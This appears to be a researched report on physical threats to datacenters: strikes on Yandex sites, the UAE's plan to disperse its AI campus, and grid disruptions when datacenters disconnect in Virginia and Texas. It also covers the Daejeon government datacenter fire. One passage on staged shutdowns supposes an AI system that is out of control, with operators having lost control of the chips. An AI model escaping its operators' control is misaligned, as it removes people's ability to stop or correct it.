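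Ten percent of Russia's 1.8 gigawatts would be 180 MW, more than Yandex lost, but the reserve is smaller than that because the decree exempts state bodies and state enterprises. Sergei Kudryashov, a consultant at Strategy Partners, objects that spare capacity alone doesn't keep a service running, since the owner also needs copies of the data and a way to switch over quickly. The reserve is also more vulnerable if most datacenters are around Moscow, because most of the reserve would be there too. Companies using the reserved machines have to leave at a day's notice, which passes some of the disruption on to their customers.

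### Did Yandex lose its supercomputers?

Ukraine attacked the datacenters that housed all three of Yandex's supercomputers, Chervonenkis, Lyapunov and Galushkin. Two were in Sasovo and one was in Vladimir. An unnamed source told Kommersant that the three account for 73 percent of Russia's supercomputing power. They use American-designed Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia can't easily replace under sanctions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

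Accounts of what happened to the supercomputers conflict. Meduza cites satellite pictures from Planet Labs showing that fire completely destroyed the wing that housed the Sasovo datacenter. Kommersant's source puts the cost of restoring the supercomputers at several hundred billion roubles, which implies severe damage. But according to UA.News, Yandex's press office says that the attacks didn't damage the machines and that the company has moved all three to new sites.

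Yandex has an interest in reassuring its customers and investors. Its claim is plausible for the machine in Vladimir, where the company reported damaged infrastructure and a complete stop but not the loss of the building. It is harder to believe for the two in Sasovo, which could have survived only if they stood outside the burned wing or Yandex got them out in time. The cost estimate is also doubtful, because it comes from one anonymous person and exceeds the 122 billion roubles that Sberbank planned to invest in its entire Balakovo campus. Oleg Shakirov, a cyber policy researcher, said in October that nobody really knew how bad the damage was, and Yandex's later statement doesn't settle the matter.

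Several experts predicted that the strikes would set Russian AI back a long way. Those forecasts depend heavily on what happened to the datacenters' chips, though even undamaged chips are useless while in transit or waiting for power. The Council on Foreign Relations article predicts almost no effect on the global AI race, because Russia was already three to five years behind the United States and China.

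The repair estimates are relevant to the dispute over how long sabotage under MAIM would delay a rival. Roman Chustuzian of the investment firm Kama Flow told Kommersant that replacing power and cooling equipment takes two to six months and a new building about a year and a half. Replacing lost supercomputers under sanctions could take two years. That supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view that a shortage of chips can make the damage last, at least against a country already cut off from the main supplier. A rival that makes its own chips or can buy them freely would recover sooner.

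Two of the damaged Yandex sites did both AI work and ordinary cloud computing, so an attacker who wanted only to disrupt daily life might have destroyed much of the country's AI hardware by accident.

### What burns and what leaks

A datacenter fire can spread toxic substances well beyond the fence. HeadTopics' *우크라이나 데이터센터 폭격, 환경오염 위험성 경고* summarises the hazards that CEOBS identified.

| Material on site | What a fire or a leak can release |
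|---|---|
| Generator fuel, oil and lubricants | Liquids that contaminate soil and water, and smoke containing polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, some of which cause cancer |
| Batteries | Toxic gases and heavy metals, including nickel, cobalt and lead |
| Plastics in electronics and cables, including PVC | Dioxins and other poisonous compounds |
| Fluorine-based fire suppressants | Hydrogen fluoride, a highly corrosive gas |
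| Cooling systems | Chemical coolants |

The dangerous materials in a datacenter are known, but CEOBS can't say how much of each escapes in an attack, how far it travels or what dose the neighbours receive. It stresses that the basic data for such an estimate are lacking and that coverage of the attacks has focused on lost services. An attack may be worse than an accidental fire because it can break fuel tanks, batteries and cooling pipes at the same time and damage the fire-suppression equipment.

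Distance from cities should help most with smoke, which thins out as it spreads. It helps less if fuel or metals reach a river or the groundwater, which can carry them to people far away. A datacenter with enough diesel to run for days protects its users better during a blackout, but it also has more fuel for a drone strike to ignite. Microsoft's Atlanta design, which leaves its AI chips without generators, would cause less pollution if bombed.

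### Moving east or digging in

On 6 October, two days before the first strike on Yandex, the deputy digital minister Yevgeny Filatov called for computing to move beyond the Urals, the mountains that separate European Russia from Siberia. He said that drones had not yet reached those regions, according to UA.News' *The son of an FSB general makes a living* (2026). The policy aims to move datacenters away from Ukraine, not away from Russian cities, so a datacenter in the middle of Novosibirsk would satisfy it.

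Companies had already begun moving data east in 2023, after drones reached Moscow. One hosting company estimated that year that the number of datacenter customers in Yekaterinburg, Novosibirsk and Vladivostok had grown by more than 80 percent in a year, compared with 17 percent in European Russia. But Delo.ua's *Під тиском дронів. Росіяни переносять дані з дата-центрів Москви за Урал* reported at the time that the east had almost no free capacity, and most of the industry was still around Moscow when Ukraine struck. An executive at RTK-TsOD, a large Russian operator, told Kommersant that the main limit on a big new datacenter is still finding enough electricity in the right place. The ministry now plans cheap loans and other support for building in the regions, with priority for those with surplus power.

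Even if the money comes, distance may not protect datacenters for long. Ukrainian drones reached Balakovo, which is on the Volga, well east of Moscow. A datacenter takes years to build and should then run for many more, and the range of drones will probably keep growing in that time.

In late October, the ministry issued guidance for datacenters that are planned, under construction or already running. The Insider's *Минцифры подготовило рекомендации для дата-центров по защите от беспилотников* describes its categories. K1 sites are strategic ones whose loss would disrupt state functions for an hour or more, and the guidance recommends putting new ones underground or in bunkers. K2 sites support important economic or social systems in a region or industry and can use solid buildings above ground. K3 sites are corporate datacenters whose loss would mainly hurt the company, and they can use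 ordinary buildings.

The guidance also tells planners to consider the distance to the national border, airfields, fuel facilities and major transport hubs, according to *Стратегические российские дата-центры предложили прятать под землёй* (2026). An enemy might attack most of these places anyway, so the rule would keep datacenters away from other targets but not necessarily away from homes. The guidance recommends that operators of existing sites make them harder to see from the air, shield cooling and power equipment from blast and fragments, jam drones electronically and coordinate with the Defence Ministry. Market participants expect all this to raise prices by up to about 10 percent.

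Yandex's datacenters don't fit the categories neatly. They are corporate property, which suggests K3, but their loss interrupted courts, banks and an internet provider. If an operator classifies sites by owner, the sites whose loss would harm the public most may get the weakest protection.

iKS-Consulting told Expert that a surface datacenter costs 1.2 to 1.3 billion roubles per megawatt and an underground one costs 30 to 40 percent more. For a 40 MW site like the one in Vladimir, the difference is roughly 14 to 21 billion roubles. Kommersant cites an estimate that a full day without any Yandex services would cost 4 billion roubles, so building underground could pay for itself if it prevented about four or five such days. The October outages were only partial, which weakens the case somewhat.

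Underground server halls need waterproofing, shaft ventilation, gas monitoring and special escape routes, and smoke from a fire would put staff in more danger than it would above ground. Anton Averyanov, who heads the technology group ST IT, warns in Kommersant's *ЦОДы ищут бункер* that buried servers turn the site into a kind of steam bath and would probably need more cooling. Pipes and cables still have to come to the surface, where a drone can hit them, and he thinks a heavier warhead could break through a layer of earth.

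Shadayev nonetheless said on 12 November that he would rather see datacenters go underground than abroad. The governor of the Kemerovo region in Siberia has offered disused coal pits, where he imagines a building extending 12 to 16 storeys below ground. Experts cited by UA.News forecast only five to ten underground datacenters of 5 to 10 MW each by 2031. Their combined capacity would be at most 100 MW, less than that of the three Yandex sites together.

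Kommersant reports that business demand for private datacenters, including ones in shipping containers, rose by 50 percent between July and October compared with the first half of the year. A small unit draws 30 to 40 kilowatts and is hardly worth attacking with a long-range drone, so dispersing servers this way may protect services quite well. It also puts batteries and servers in company yards, many of them presumably in cities, though a fire in a single container would be far smaller than the one in Sasovo.

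## The United Arab Emirates' plan to split up its AI campus

Companies are building an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that is planned for 5 gigawatts. That is about sixty times the 82 megawatts planned for Sberbank's unfinished datacenter, the largest Russian site of known size that Ukraine struck. After Iran's strikes on Amazon in March, Emirati officials reportedly began to reconsider putting so much computing in one place.

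### The original campus

The UAE and the United States announced the campus during President Trump's visit in May 2025. The plan was for about 26 square kilometres of datacenters in Abu Dhabi, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, leads the project. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt datacenter whose partners include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. Construction began in 2025, and the first 200 MW were due to start running in 2026.

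At full size, the campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Many people might also depend on it. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that Stargate UAE alone could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced AI models. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, speaks of a potential four billion users (The National, *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*, 2026). Both men are promoting the project, but if Ellison is even partly right, one attack could interrupt services across the government.

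On 3 April 2026, Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari, an Iranian military spokesman, threatened American and Israeli facilities with "complete and utter annihilation" in a video that singled out Stargate UAE, Tom's Hardware reported. The threat was conditional on the United States carrying out its own threats against Iranian power plants, according to *Iran threat puts Stargate UAE data centre in focus* (Tarre, 2026).

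The video included a map of the site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people later confirmed to Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra, an air base on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi that hosts American troops. The location had not been public.

### What Reuters reported

Reuters described the redesign on 11 September, citing six unnamed people, including an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Some of the changes have more support than others.

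| Reported change | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|
| A network of datacenters across the country instead of one campus | Four |
| Some underground construction | Four |
| Drone and missile interceptors, and electronic jamming | Three |
| Halls inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's | Two |
| First phase continues, with added protection against air attack | Two |
| Blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling | One |

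Reuters couldn't find out how close officials were to a final plan or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were "subject to continuous review". This reply is compatible with the redesign but doesn't confirm it. OpenAI said only that it was making good progress.

Later coverage adds little independent evidence. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) presents the change as settled in its headline but says its publisher had not confirmed it. In late October, EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) still called the plan unfinished, and The National still described a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The report is still plausible, partly because the UAE is considering similar protection elsewhere. *UAE infrastructure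 moves underground* (Warner, 2026) reports that Dubai may put parts of its new airport underground.

The threats have continued. In a CNN interview published at the end of November, Mohsen Rezaei, head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened American datacenters under construction in the region if the United States resumed the war. He named no site and didn't say anyone had ordered an attack, according to IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'*. Construction across the Gulf has generally gone on despite much higher insurance costs, EnterpriseAM reports.

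### One site or ten

The UAE could build the full 5 gigawatts on one remote campus, on one campus beside an air base, or on ten sites of 500 megawatts each.

| | One remote campus | One campus beside a base | Ten dispersed sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity lost if a strike stops one site | 5 GW (100%) | 5 GW (100%) | 0.5 GW (10%) |
| Places to defend | 1 | 1, perhaps partly covered by the base | 10 |
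| Communities exposed | 1 at most | 1, already at risk from attacks on the base | Up to 10 |
| Power | One very large supply | One very large supply, perhaps competing with the base's needs | Ten smaller supplies, each with its own backup |
| Cooling | Shared spare equipment | Shared spare equipment | Spare equipment at every site |
| Data links | Mostly short cables within the campus | Mostly short cables within the campus | Long, fast links between sites |

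A strike shuts down a whole campus only if it hits something that every building needs, such as the main substation. A drone that hits one 100 MW hall removes 2 percent of total capacity in all three designs. G42 could therefore get some of the benefit of dispersal on one campus by giving each group of halls its own power and cooling. A fire or a large attack could still reach several groups at once.

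Dispersal also spreads the air defences more thinly. Suppose the UAE has enough interceptors to stop 90 percent of the drones sent at one site, but only 50 percent if it has to divide them among ten. Suppose also that any drone that gets through shuts down the site it hits, and that the attacker divides its drones equally among the sites.

| Drones sent | Average loss, one site | Chance of losing everything, one site | Average loss, ten sites | Chance of losing everything, ten sites |
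|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 GW | 65% | 2.5 GW | 0.1% |
| 20 | 4.4 GW | 88% | 3.8 GW | 6% |
| 100 | 5 GW | Nearly 100% | 5 GW | 99% |

With ten drones, the single site has a 65 percent chance of being hit, the same as the Moscow datacenter in the earlier example. With ten sites, each faces one drone and has an even chance of shutting down, so the average loss is half of the 5 gigawatts. Splitting the campus lowers the average loss by only about a quarter, but it almost eliminates the chance of losing all of it.

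For the people who depend on the datacenters, avoiding a total loss probably matters more. If half the computers survive, the operator can keep hospitals and emergency services running and make everyone else wait. That works only if the surviving sites already have the software and data those services need.

Neither design offers much protection against 100 drones. Iran fired hundreds of missiles and drones in its retaliation, according to IBTimes UK, though at targets in several countries. The UAE might need about ten times as many interceptors to make each of ten sites as safe as the single site. The average loss from ten drones would then fall to 0.5 GW.

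The case for dispersal is stronger when the concern is harm to the grid. If 5 gigawatts equals a quarter of current demand, the campus would account for about a fifth of the total once it was running, and suddenly losing that much demand could harm the grid. Each of the ten smaller sites would account for about 2 percent. This assumes that the datacenters draw their power from the public grid and that an attacker doesn't stop them all at once.

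Splitting up the campus could increase or reduce the harm to people nearby if a site were attacked. The UAE is mostly flat desert, so it could probably find ten places with few neighbours. But every site also needs power, roads and workers, which are easier to find near towns. Ten sites on the edges of towns would expose more people than one campus in the desert, even though each site would have less to burn.

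### What dispersal costs

Separate sites can't share spare equipment. If cooling comes in 100-megawatt units and every site keeps one spare, a single 5-gigawatt campus needs 51 units. Ten 500-megawatt sites need six each, or 60 in all, which is about 18 percent more. The same arithmetic applies to backup generators. Each site also needs its own grid connection, guards and repair crews.

Dispersal also requires more very fast links between sites and makes it harder to use all the chips as one supercomputer, as the French technology site KultureGeek points out in *Les Émirats vont disperser et fortifier leur mégaprojet de data centers IA*. But a 500 MW site would still have about 40 percent of the power of Colossus 2, enough to train large models by itself. Answering users' questions is easier to divide among sites, because each answer needs only a small part of the capacity. Dispersal would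 therefore hinder Peng's ambition to export AI services less than it would hinder training one enormous model.

The reported plan would not produce ten equal sites. If the 1-gigawatt first phase stays near Al Dhafra and the other 4 gigawatts go elsewhere, a strike that stopped the first phase would still remove 20 percent of the total planned capacity, and a far larger share of the working capacity while the other sites were unfinished.

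All of the new sites would also be within Iran's reach, as Amazon's were. Core42, another Emirati AI company, is expanding a site in New York to 60 MW and has leased 20 MW in Minneapolis, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026). Copies of essential services at these American sites would be much safer from Iranian drones, but the two sites together have less than 2 percent of the capacity planned for the campus. The government would also have to accept keeping its data in the United States.

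Recovery also depends partly on the US government. G42 and Core42 can buy advanced American chips without an export licence until 6 April 2027. After that, they may need new permission unless they have become American companies. OpenAI and Oracle don't need an export licence for their own projects in the UAE, which might make it easier to replace chips lost at Stargate.

### The air base next door

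An air base may have radar and interceptors that also protect its neighbours, but it is an obvious target. Drones aimed at the runway can miss and hit nearby sites, and wreckage from drones that defenders shoot down can fall on them too.

If being near the base cut the share of drones that get through from 50 percent to 10 percent, the campus would take fewer hits there than alone in the desert as long as it faced less than five times as many drones. That total would include stray drones meant for the base. If interceptors ran low, the defenders might also save them to protect aircraft and troops, leaving the campus without protection.

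Reuters says Al Dhafra has been a target during the war, and Faye Simanjuntak, a fellow at the Asia Society, also describes Iranian attacks on American military facilities in the UAE and other Gulf states. There is much less evidence that the base has made the campus a target. Iran has mostly threatened AI infrastructure because of who owns it and what it does. The Revolutionary Guards' March list of potential targets included G42, and Iran didn't cite a neighbouring base as the reason when it struck Amazon's datacenters. Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) takes the threat to Stargate seriously because the American military increasingly relies on AI infrastructure, which would be true wherever the campus stood.

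The evidence that the base protects the campus is even weaker. Gulf News' *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* notes that Gulf states have intercepted attacks and protected critical infrastructure, but it doesn't mention Al Dhafra. If the first phase is getting extra protection against air attack, its planners evidently don't think the base's defences are enough. They also seem willing to leave a $30 billion project there, perhaps because they consider the danger acceptable or have spent too much to move.

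The UAE's case therefore offers some evidence that a base endangers its neighbours, and almost none that it protects them. A base in the United States would be much farther from Iranian drones, so the balance between danger and protection could be quite different there.

### Hardening instead of distance

Building a datacenter away from a city protects the neighbours but leaves the computers just as easy to hit. Hardening the building mainly protects the computers and the services that run on them. It can also protect the neighbours if it prevents a fire, but an attacker may use a heavier weapon against a stronger building.

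Hardening is expensive and may not work against repeated swarms of cheap drones or attacks on the power supply, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Concrete around the server halls doesn't protect a substation several kilometres away. Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach to power* (2026) reports that Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cyber security, calls datacenters critical national infrastructure and wants protection to extend to substations, cable routes and undersea links. For ordinary services, the extra backup power and cooling that one of Reuters' sources mentioned may be better value than hardening the buildings.

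Building the halls inside mountains would combine distance with very strong walls. The UAE's mountains are in the north and northeast, partly in the emirate of Ras Al Khaimah, which is closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is. Defenders there would have less warning of an attack, though a drone would struggle to do much damage through solid rock. The entrances, power lines and cooling equipment would still be exposed.

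Putting military data in these halls would also be a form of workload separation, but as with Amazon's datacenters, Iran could not easily check that the military's work had left the other sites.

The redesign conflicts with the advice in *Superintelligence Strategy* to leave AI datacenters unfortified. That advice was meant for a contest between major AI powers. The UAE is worried about its neighbour Iran, which has already bombed datacenters in the UAE, and it has little reason to stay vulnerable to Iran so that China can more easily sabotage an American AI project. Yet the same concrete and interceptors would protect against both Iran and China. An agreement to leave AI datacenters exposed would therefore be hard to extend to the Gulf, unless the most dangerous training took place somewhere else.

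## Two shutdowns without an enemy: Virginia in 2024 and South Korea in 2025

Splitting a large campus into ten sites, as the UAE is considering, protects the electricity grid only if the sites don't all disconnect at once. On 10 July 2024, a fault on one power line in Northern Virginia caused datacenters across the area to switch to their own power almost together, which disturbed the grid by removing about 1,500 MW of demand. In September 2025, a battery fire in the South Korean city of Daejeon stopped more than 700 government computer systems. Neither event was an attack. The fire mostly harmed people who needed the government services.

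### How one faulty line removed 1,500 megawatts

The *Incident Review* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, traces the Virginia event to a lightning arrestor, a device that protects equipment from voltage surges, which failed on a 230-kilovolt line at about 7 pm. Protective switches cut the line off within a fraction of a second and then reconnected it automatically, in case the fault had cleared. The fault hadn't cleared, so each attempt caused another, for a total of six in 82 seconds. Each fault lowered the local voltage to between 25 and 40 percent of normal for at most 66 thousandths of a second.

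Datacenters protect themselves against such dips with an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which switches the computers to batteries as soon as the voltage falls. A battery UPS normally switches them back to the grid once the voltage recovers. But at many of the Virginia datacenters, the control system also counts the dips. Typically, after three within a minute, it moves the datacenter to backup power until somebody reconnects it to the grid by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand dropped off the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours. Some datacenters use a flywheel and a diesel engine instead of batteries, and staff usually have to reconnect those by hand too.

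*Data Center Event*, a NERC presentation (Bauer, 2025), counts about 60 datacenter load points that disconnected, at 25 to 30 substations. One datacenter may have several load points, so the common claim that about 60 datacenters disconnected may be too high. The largest single loss was 85 MW, which is small for an AI campus. Spreading the demand over 60 points did not protect the grid, because the same voltage dip reached all of them and similar equipment reacted in similar ways. Shalin Savalia, who works on datacenter power systems at AWS, partly blames standard designs. He writes in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that companies copied these designs from campus to campus, and that the campuses now disconnect together as a result. Dispersal reduces grid harm only if the sites are too far apart to be affected by the same fault, or if their equipment can tolerate it.

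The datacenters' customers probably noticed nothing. The backup systems that protected them also took the demand off the grid, and many of the diesel generators presumably ran for hours in a densely populated area.

### Why frequency and voltage rise

North American grids run on alternating current at 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). Generators in most power stations spin in step with it. Steam, gas or water turns them, and the demand for electricity acts as a brake. When a large part of that demand vanishes, the brake weakens, but the steam, gas or water keeps pushing just as hard for the first few seconds. The generators speed up, and the frequency rises with them, until automatic controls called governors reduce the push.

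Heavy spinning machines resist a change of speed, which engineers call inertia. The more energy the machines store, the more slowly the frequency moves, as ERCOT's *Inertia* (2018) explains. (ERCOT, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, runs most of that state's grid.) In the first moments, the rise in hertz per second is roughly

60 × lost demand ÷ (2 × stored energy).

Suppose a grid loses 1,500 MW of demand and its spinning machines store 200,000 megawatt-seconds of energy. The frequency starts to rise at 60 × 1,500 ÷ (2 × 200,000), or about 0.23 Hz per second. On a grid that stores five times as much energy, it starts to rise at 0.045 Hz per second.

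Voltage rises for a different reason. It falls along a heavily loaded line, much as water pressure falls along a pipe when many taps are open, so utilities install capacitors near large groups of users to raise it. When those users disconnect, the voltage falls less along the line, but the capacitors still raise it, so it goes above normal. High voltage can damage equipment or make other users disconnect.

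In Virginia the frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and returned to normal in about four minutes. The voltage reached 107 percent of normal, and operators lowered it by switching off capacitors. NERC didn't consider either peak dangerous. Virginia belongs to the Eastern Interconnection, a single grid covering most of the eastern half of the United States and Canada, whose many power stations could share the adjustment. The hour probably helped too, because demand is usually high on a July evening and power stations have plenty of output to cut. Savalia points out that generators already running at their minimum can't go lower, which would make the same loss of demand harder to absorb on a mild night.

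### The same loss on a smaller grid

Texas has its own grid, which lost a similar amount of demand at 3:50 am on 7 December 2022 (Gravois 2025, *ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events 2020-2024*). Most of the lost demand came from oil and gas facilities and other users, not datacenters, but the grid's frequency depends on how much demand disappears, regardless of what it was for.

| | Northern Virginia, July 2024 | West Texas, December 2022 |
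|---|---|---|
| Demand lost | About 1,500 MW | About 1,560 MW |
| Highest frequency | 60.047 Hz | 60.235 Hz |
| Time to recover | About 4 minutes | 12 minutes 27 seconds |

The frequency rose five times as far in Texas, mostly because its grid is smaller and perhaps because of the time of night. Frequency is practically the same everywhere on a connected grid, so losing 1,560 MW in the middle of Dallas would have raised it about as much. The difference therefore doesn't show that remote places are more dangerous.

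Remoteness matters because remote areas often have few power lines and power stations. There, a fault lowers the voltage more widely, so more users may disconnect, and the voltage then rises more when they do. Gravois estimated in May 2025 that one severe fault in Far West Texas could disconnect 1 gigawatt or more of large computing loads, and warned that similar events might occur in other weak parts of the grid. Much of the planned growth is in such places. In a study of conditions in 2030 and 2031, ERCOT (2025) placed about 11.3 of the 15.2 gigawatts of large electronic loads in West Texas, the Panhandle and nearby areas.

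A remote campus can also overload the lines that lead to the cities. If it suddenly stops using power from nearby wind farms, that power flows out of the region instead, and the flow on the outgoing lines may jump above their safe limit. *Engaging with Large Loads*, by the grid engineers' group ESIG, reports that ERCOT has lowered some of these limits to leave room for such a jump. Power stations behind the lines then have to hold back some of their output even when nothing goes wrong. A campus beside a city with many strong lines would cause less of this problem.

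### The July 2026 event and the Texas limit

On 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure shut down another 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia, and far more demand left the grid than in 2024. PJM, the regional grid operator serving 13 states and Washington, D.C., reported that 2,970 MW of datacenter demand first switched to backup power, which raised the voltage. The high voltage then caused a second wave of 1,099 MW to leave. Dominion, the local utility, puts the total loss at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the two waves combined. Henry's *Large Load Risk* gives roughly 3,000 MW, perhaps because that figure covers only the first wave.

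PJM lost almost 4 percent of its demand. Its operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, while NERC's standard allows 30. PJM reported large swings in frequency and voltage but no significant effect on reliability. The second wave is still worrying because the first one caused it. If more datacenters had been as sensitive to high voltage, there might have been a third.

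ERCOT's *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026) gives 3,200 MW as the most demand that the Texas grid can lose at once without risking unstable frequency. In 2025, ERCOT used a threshold of 2,600 MW. The table compares several losses with the current limit.

| Sudden loss | Size | Share of the Texas limit |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, July 2024 | 1,500 MW | 47% |
| Colossus 2 at full power, with cooling | 1,500 to 1,900 MW | 47 to 59% |
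| Virginia, July 2026 | 3,800 MW | 119% |
| The UAE campus at its planned 5 GW | 5,000 MW | 156% |

The figure for Colossus 2 includes overheads of 20 to 50 percent on top of Epoch AI's estimate of its IT power. The loss to the public grid would be smaller if the campus's own turbines were supplying part of that power. Still, one campus could now cause a loss as large as the one that involved dozens of datacenter connections in 2024. Two campuses of that size on the same weak line could approach or exceed the Texas limit, and a single 5-gigawatt campus would exceed it.

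The limit may be stricter than necessary for datacenters that quickly switch from batteries back to grid power. ERCOT's *FAQ* (2025) says an earlier study of load loss assumed that lost demand would not return. That assumption was reasonable for most of the demand lost in Virginia in 2024, which stayed off the grid for hours.

ERCOT found four groups of large users that could each exceed 3,200 MW in a single disturbance if they drew all the power they have permission to use. In June 2026 all four were still below that level. ERCOT says it may restrict them if they approach it.

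According to *PGRR 122 Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load* (Huang, 2026), an ERCOT presentation, new power lines would be ineffective in most of the cases tested, because the datacenters disconnect themselves when the voltage dips. More lines do help when a fault physically cuts off a campus. A 2025 Texas rule requires newer projects to arrange their connections so that a single fault on the grid can't cut off more than 1,000 MW. A campus drawing 5,000 MW from the grid would therefore need to divide its supply into at least five parts.

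### Shutting down in stages

PJM's operators could rebalance the grid in nine minutes after losing about 3,800 MW without warning. With a warning, they could lower generation as demand fell and switch off capacitors before voltage rose.

Suppose a 5-gigawatt campus shuts down in ten steps of 500 MW, five minutes apart. The last step comes 45 minutes after the first. Each step is a third of the 2024 Virginia loss, and the operators have time to rebalance the grid before the next one. On a small or weak grid, the steps might have to be smaller. This would remove most of the danger of the shutdown itself, though a fault could still disconnect the campus during the 45 minutes.

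Forty-five minutes may be too long for a shutdown if an AI system is out of control. But the computing and the power use don't have to stop together. An operator could in principle end a training job within seconds and then give the chips extra work, as Microsoft does in quiet periods, so that their power use falls gradually. That requires control of the chips, which the operator may have lost in this kind of emergency.

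NERC warns that reconnecting a large block of demand all at once can disturb the grid much as losing it did, and wants agreements with large users to specify how quickly they may reconnect. The datacenters that disconnected in 2024 came back without serious trouble.

PJM proposed letting new large users connect without bringing matching new power supply if they agreed to cut consumption ahead of a grid emergency. This would have made planned reductions more common. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the American transmission grid, rejected the proposal on 9 October 2026, partly because it intruded on the states' authority over retail electricity rates, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*. FERC did approve a PJM registry of users that draw 50 MW or more, so operators should at least know where the large loads are.

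### Rules made since 2024

Regulators have mostly tried to make datacenters "ride through" a voltage dip, meaning stay connected or return within seconds. Texas was the quickest to act. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) records that the state's utility commission approved a ride-through rule on 9 July 2026, which sets how long a large datacenter must tolerate low voltage. The rule took effect on 1 August.

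| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time the datacenter must stay connected |
|---|---|
| 80 to 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50 to 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| 35 to 50% | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35% | 0.15 seconds |

Under the Texas rule, datacenters may use less power during a deep dip but must return to at least 90 percent of their earlier consumption within two seconds after the voltage recovers. The longest dip in Virginia in 2024 lasted less than half the shortest time in the table, so a datacenter that followed the rule would have stayed connected through any one of the dips. Disconnecting for hours after counting three dips would have defeated the rule's purpose.

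The rule exempts datacenters that were running, or had signed the necessary agreements and met certain other conditions, by 14 November 2025. Huang says this exempts most existing and soon-to-open datacenters, so the rule will do little about the four groups that ERCOT identified. A datacenter that breaks the rule has to find the cause, write a plan and carry it out, and the standard deadlines for these steps add up to almost a year. ERCOT can order it to disconnect sooner if it poses an imminent risk. The Texas Blockchain Council, which represents cryptocurrency miners, argued that ERCOT had no authority to impose such requirements on electricity customers.

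National rules are moving more slowly. NERC set up a task force on large loads in August 2024, and NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) concluded that the organization had to act immediately. After an earlier alert showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures, NERC sent them a new one in May 2026, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026). It lists seven actions, but companies face no penalty for ignoring them, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026).

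On 16 July, six days before the largest Virginia event, FERC ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards by the end of the year. The standards passed NERC's final ballot in October. As drafted, they apply to computing loads of 50 MW or more on lines of at least 100 kilovolts (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). That threshold will cover every large AI campus, but it might exclude some of the datacenters involved in 2024, when the average loss per load point was about 25 MW. The number excluded depends on whether regulators count neighbouring load points together.

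The first set of standards doesn't include ride-through, which PJM expects NERC to cover in 2027. Rather than wait, PJM asked FERC to approve its own ride-through requirements, as it announced on 16 November (PJM, 2026). *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* reports that NERC had also submitted its proposal by the end of November (Patel, 2026). At the start of December, datacenters in Northern Virginia could therefore still disconnect as they had in July.

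### The battery fire in Daejeon

The National Information Resources Service runs South Korea's government datacenters. On the evening of 26 September 2025, 13 workers were replacing batteries in a fifth-floor server room at its Daejeon headquarters when sparks from a lithium-ion battery started a fire, according to The Korea Times (2025). The batteries were part of the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which is meant to keep the computers running in an emergency. Firefighters contained the fire after 10 hours and put it out after almost 22. About 100 people left safely, and one worker suffered minor burns.

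The fire caused one minor injury, so moving the datacenter away from Daejeon, one of the country's largest cities, could hardly have reduced injuries. The loss of services spread well beyond the city. w.media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025) reports that the fire affected the main government portal, Government24, and financial and tax services, and notes that Daejeon is about 140 km from Seoul. Busan Metropolitan City, on the south coast, opened an emergency headquarters two days after the fire to deal with disrupted public services.

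Officials first counted 647 stopped systems, of which 436 served the public and 211 were internal. The fire had damaged 96 of these, and staff shut down the other 551, about 85 percent, as a precaution, as Asia Business Daily reported in *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems (Comprehensive)*. Officials raised the total to 709 on 9 October.

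On 9 October, almost two weeks after the fire, only 27.2 percent of the 709 systems were working, according to Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*. About 516 were still down. No more than 96 of those had fire damage, so at least 420 were down despite escaping direct fire damage. Shutting these systems down may have saved the machines, but the government couldn't run them again until it had restored power, cooling and probably other systems they relied on.

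The government graded its systems by priority, with the most important in grade 1. The table shows how many were working three and four weeks after the fire, using official figures reported in two Asia Business Daily articles, *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored... 21 Days After Incident* and *Restoration Rate of Government Network Systems Reaches 67.8%... 'Munseo24' Service Resumes*.

| Grade | Systems stopped | Working on 17 October | Working on 24 October |
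|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 31 (78%) | 34 (85%) |
| 2 | 68 | 41 (60%) | 52 (76%) |
| 3 | 261 | 146 (56%) | 183 (70%) |
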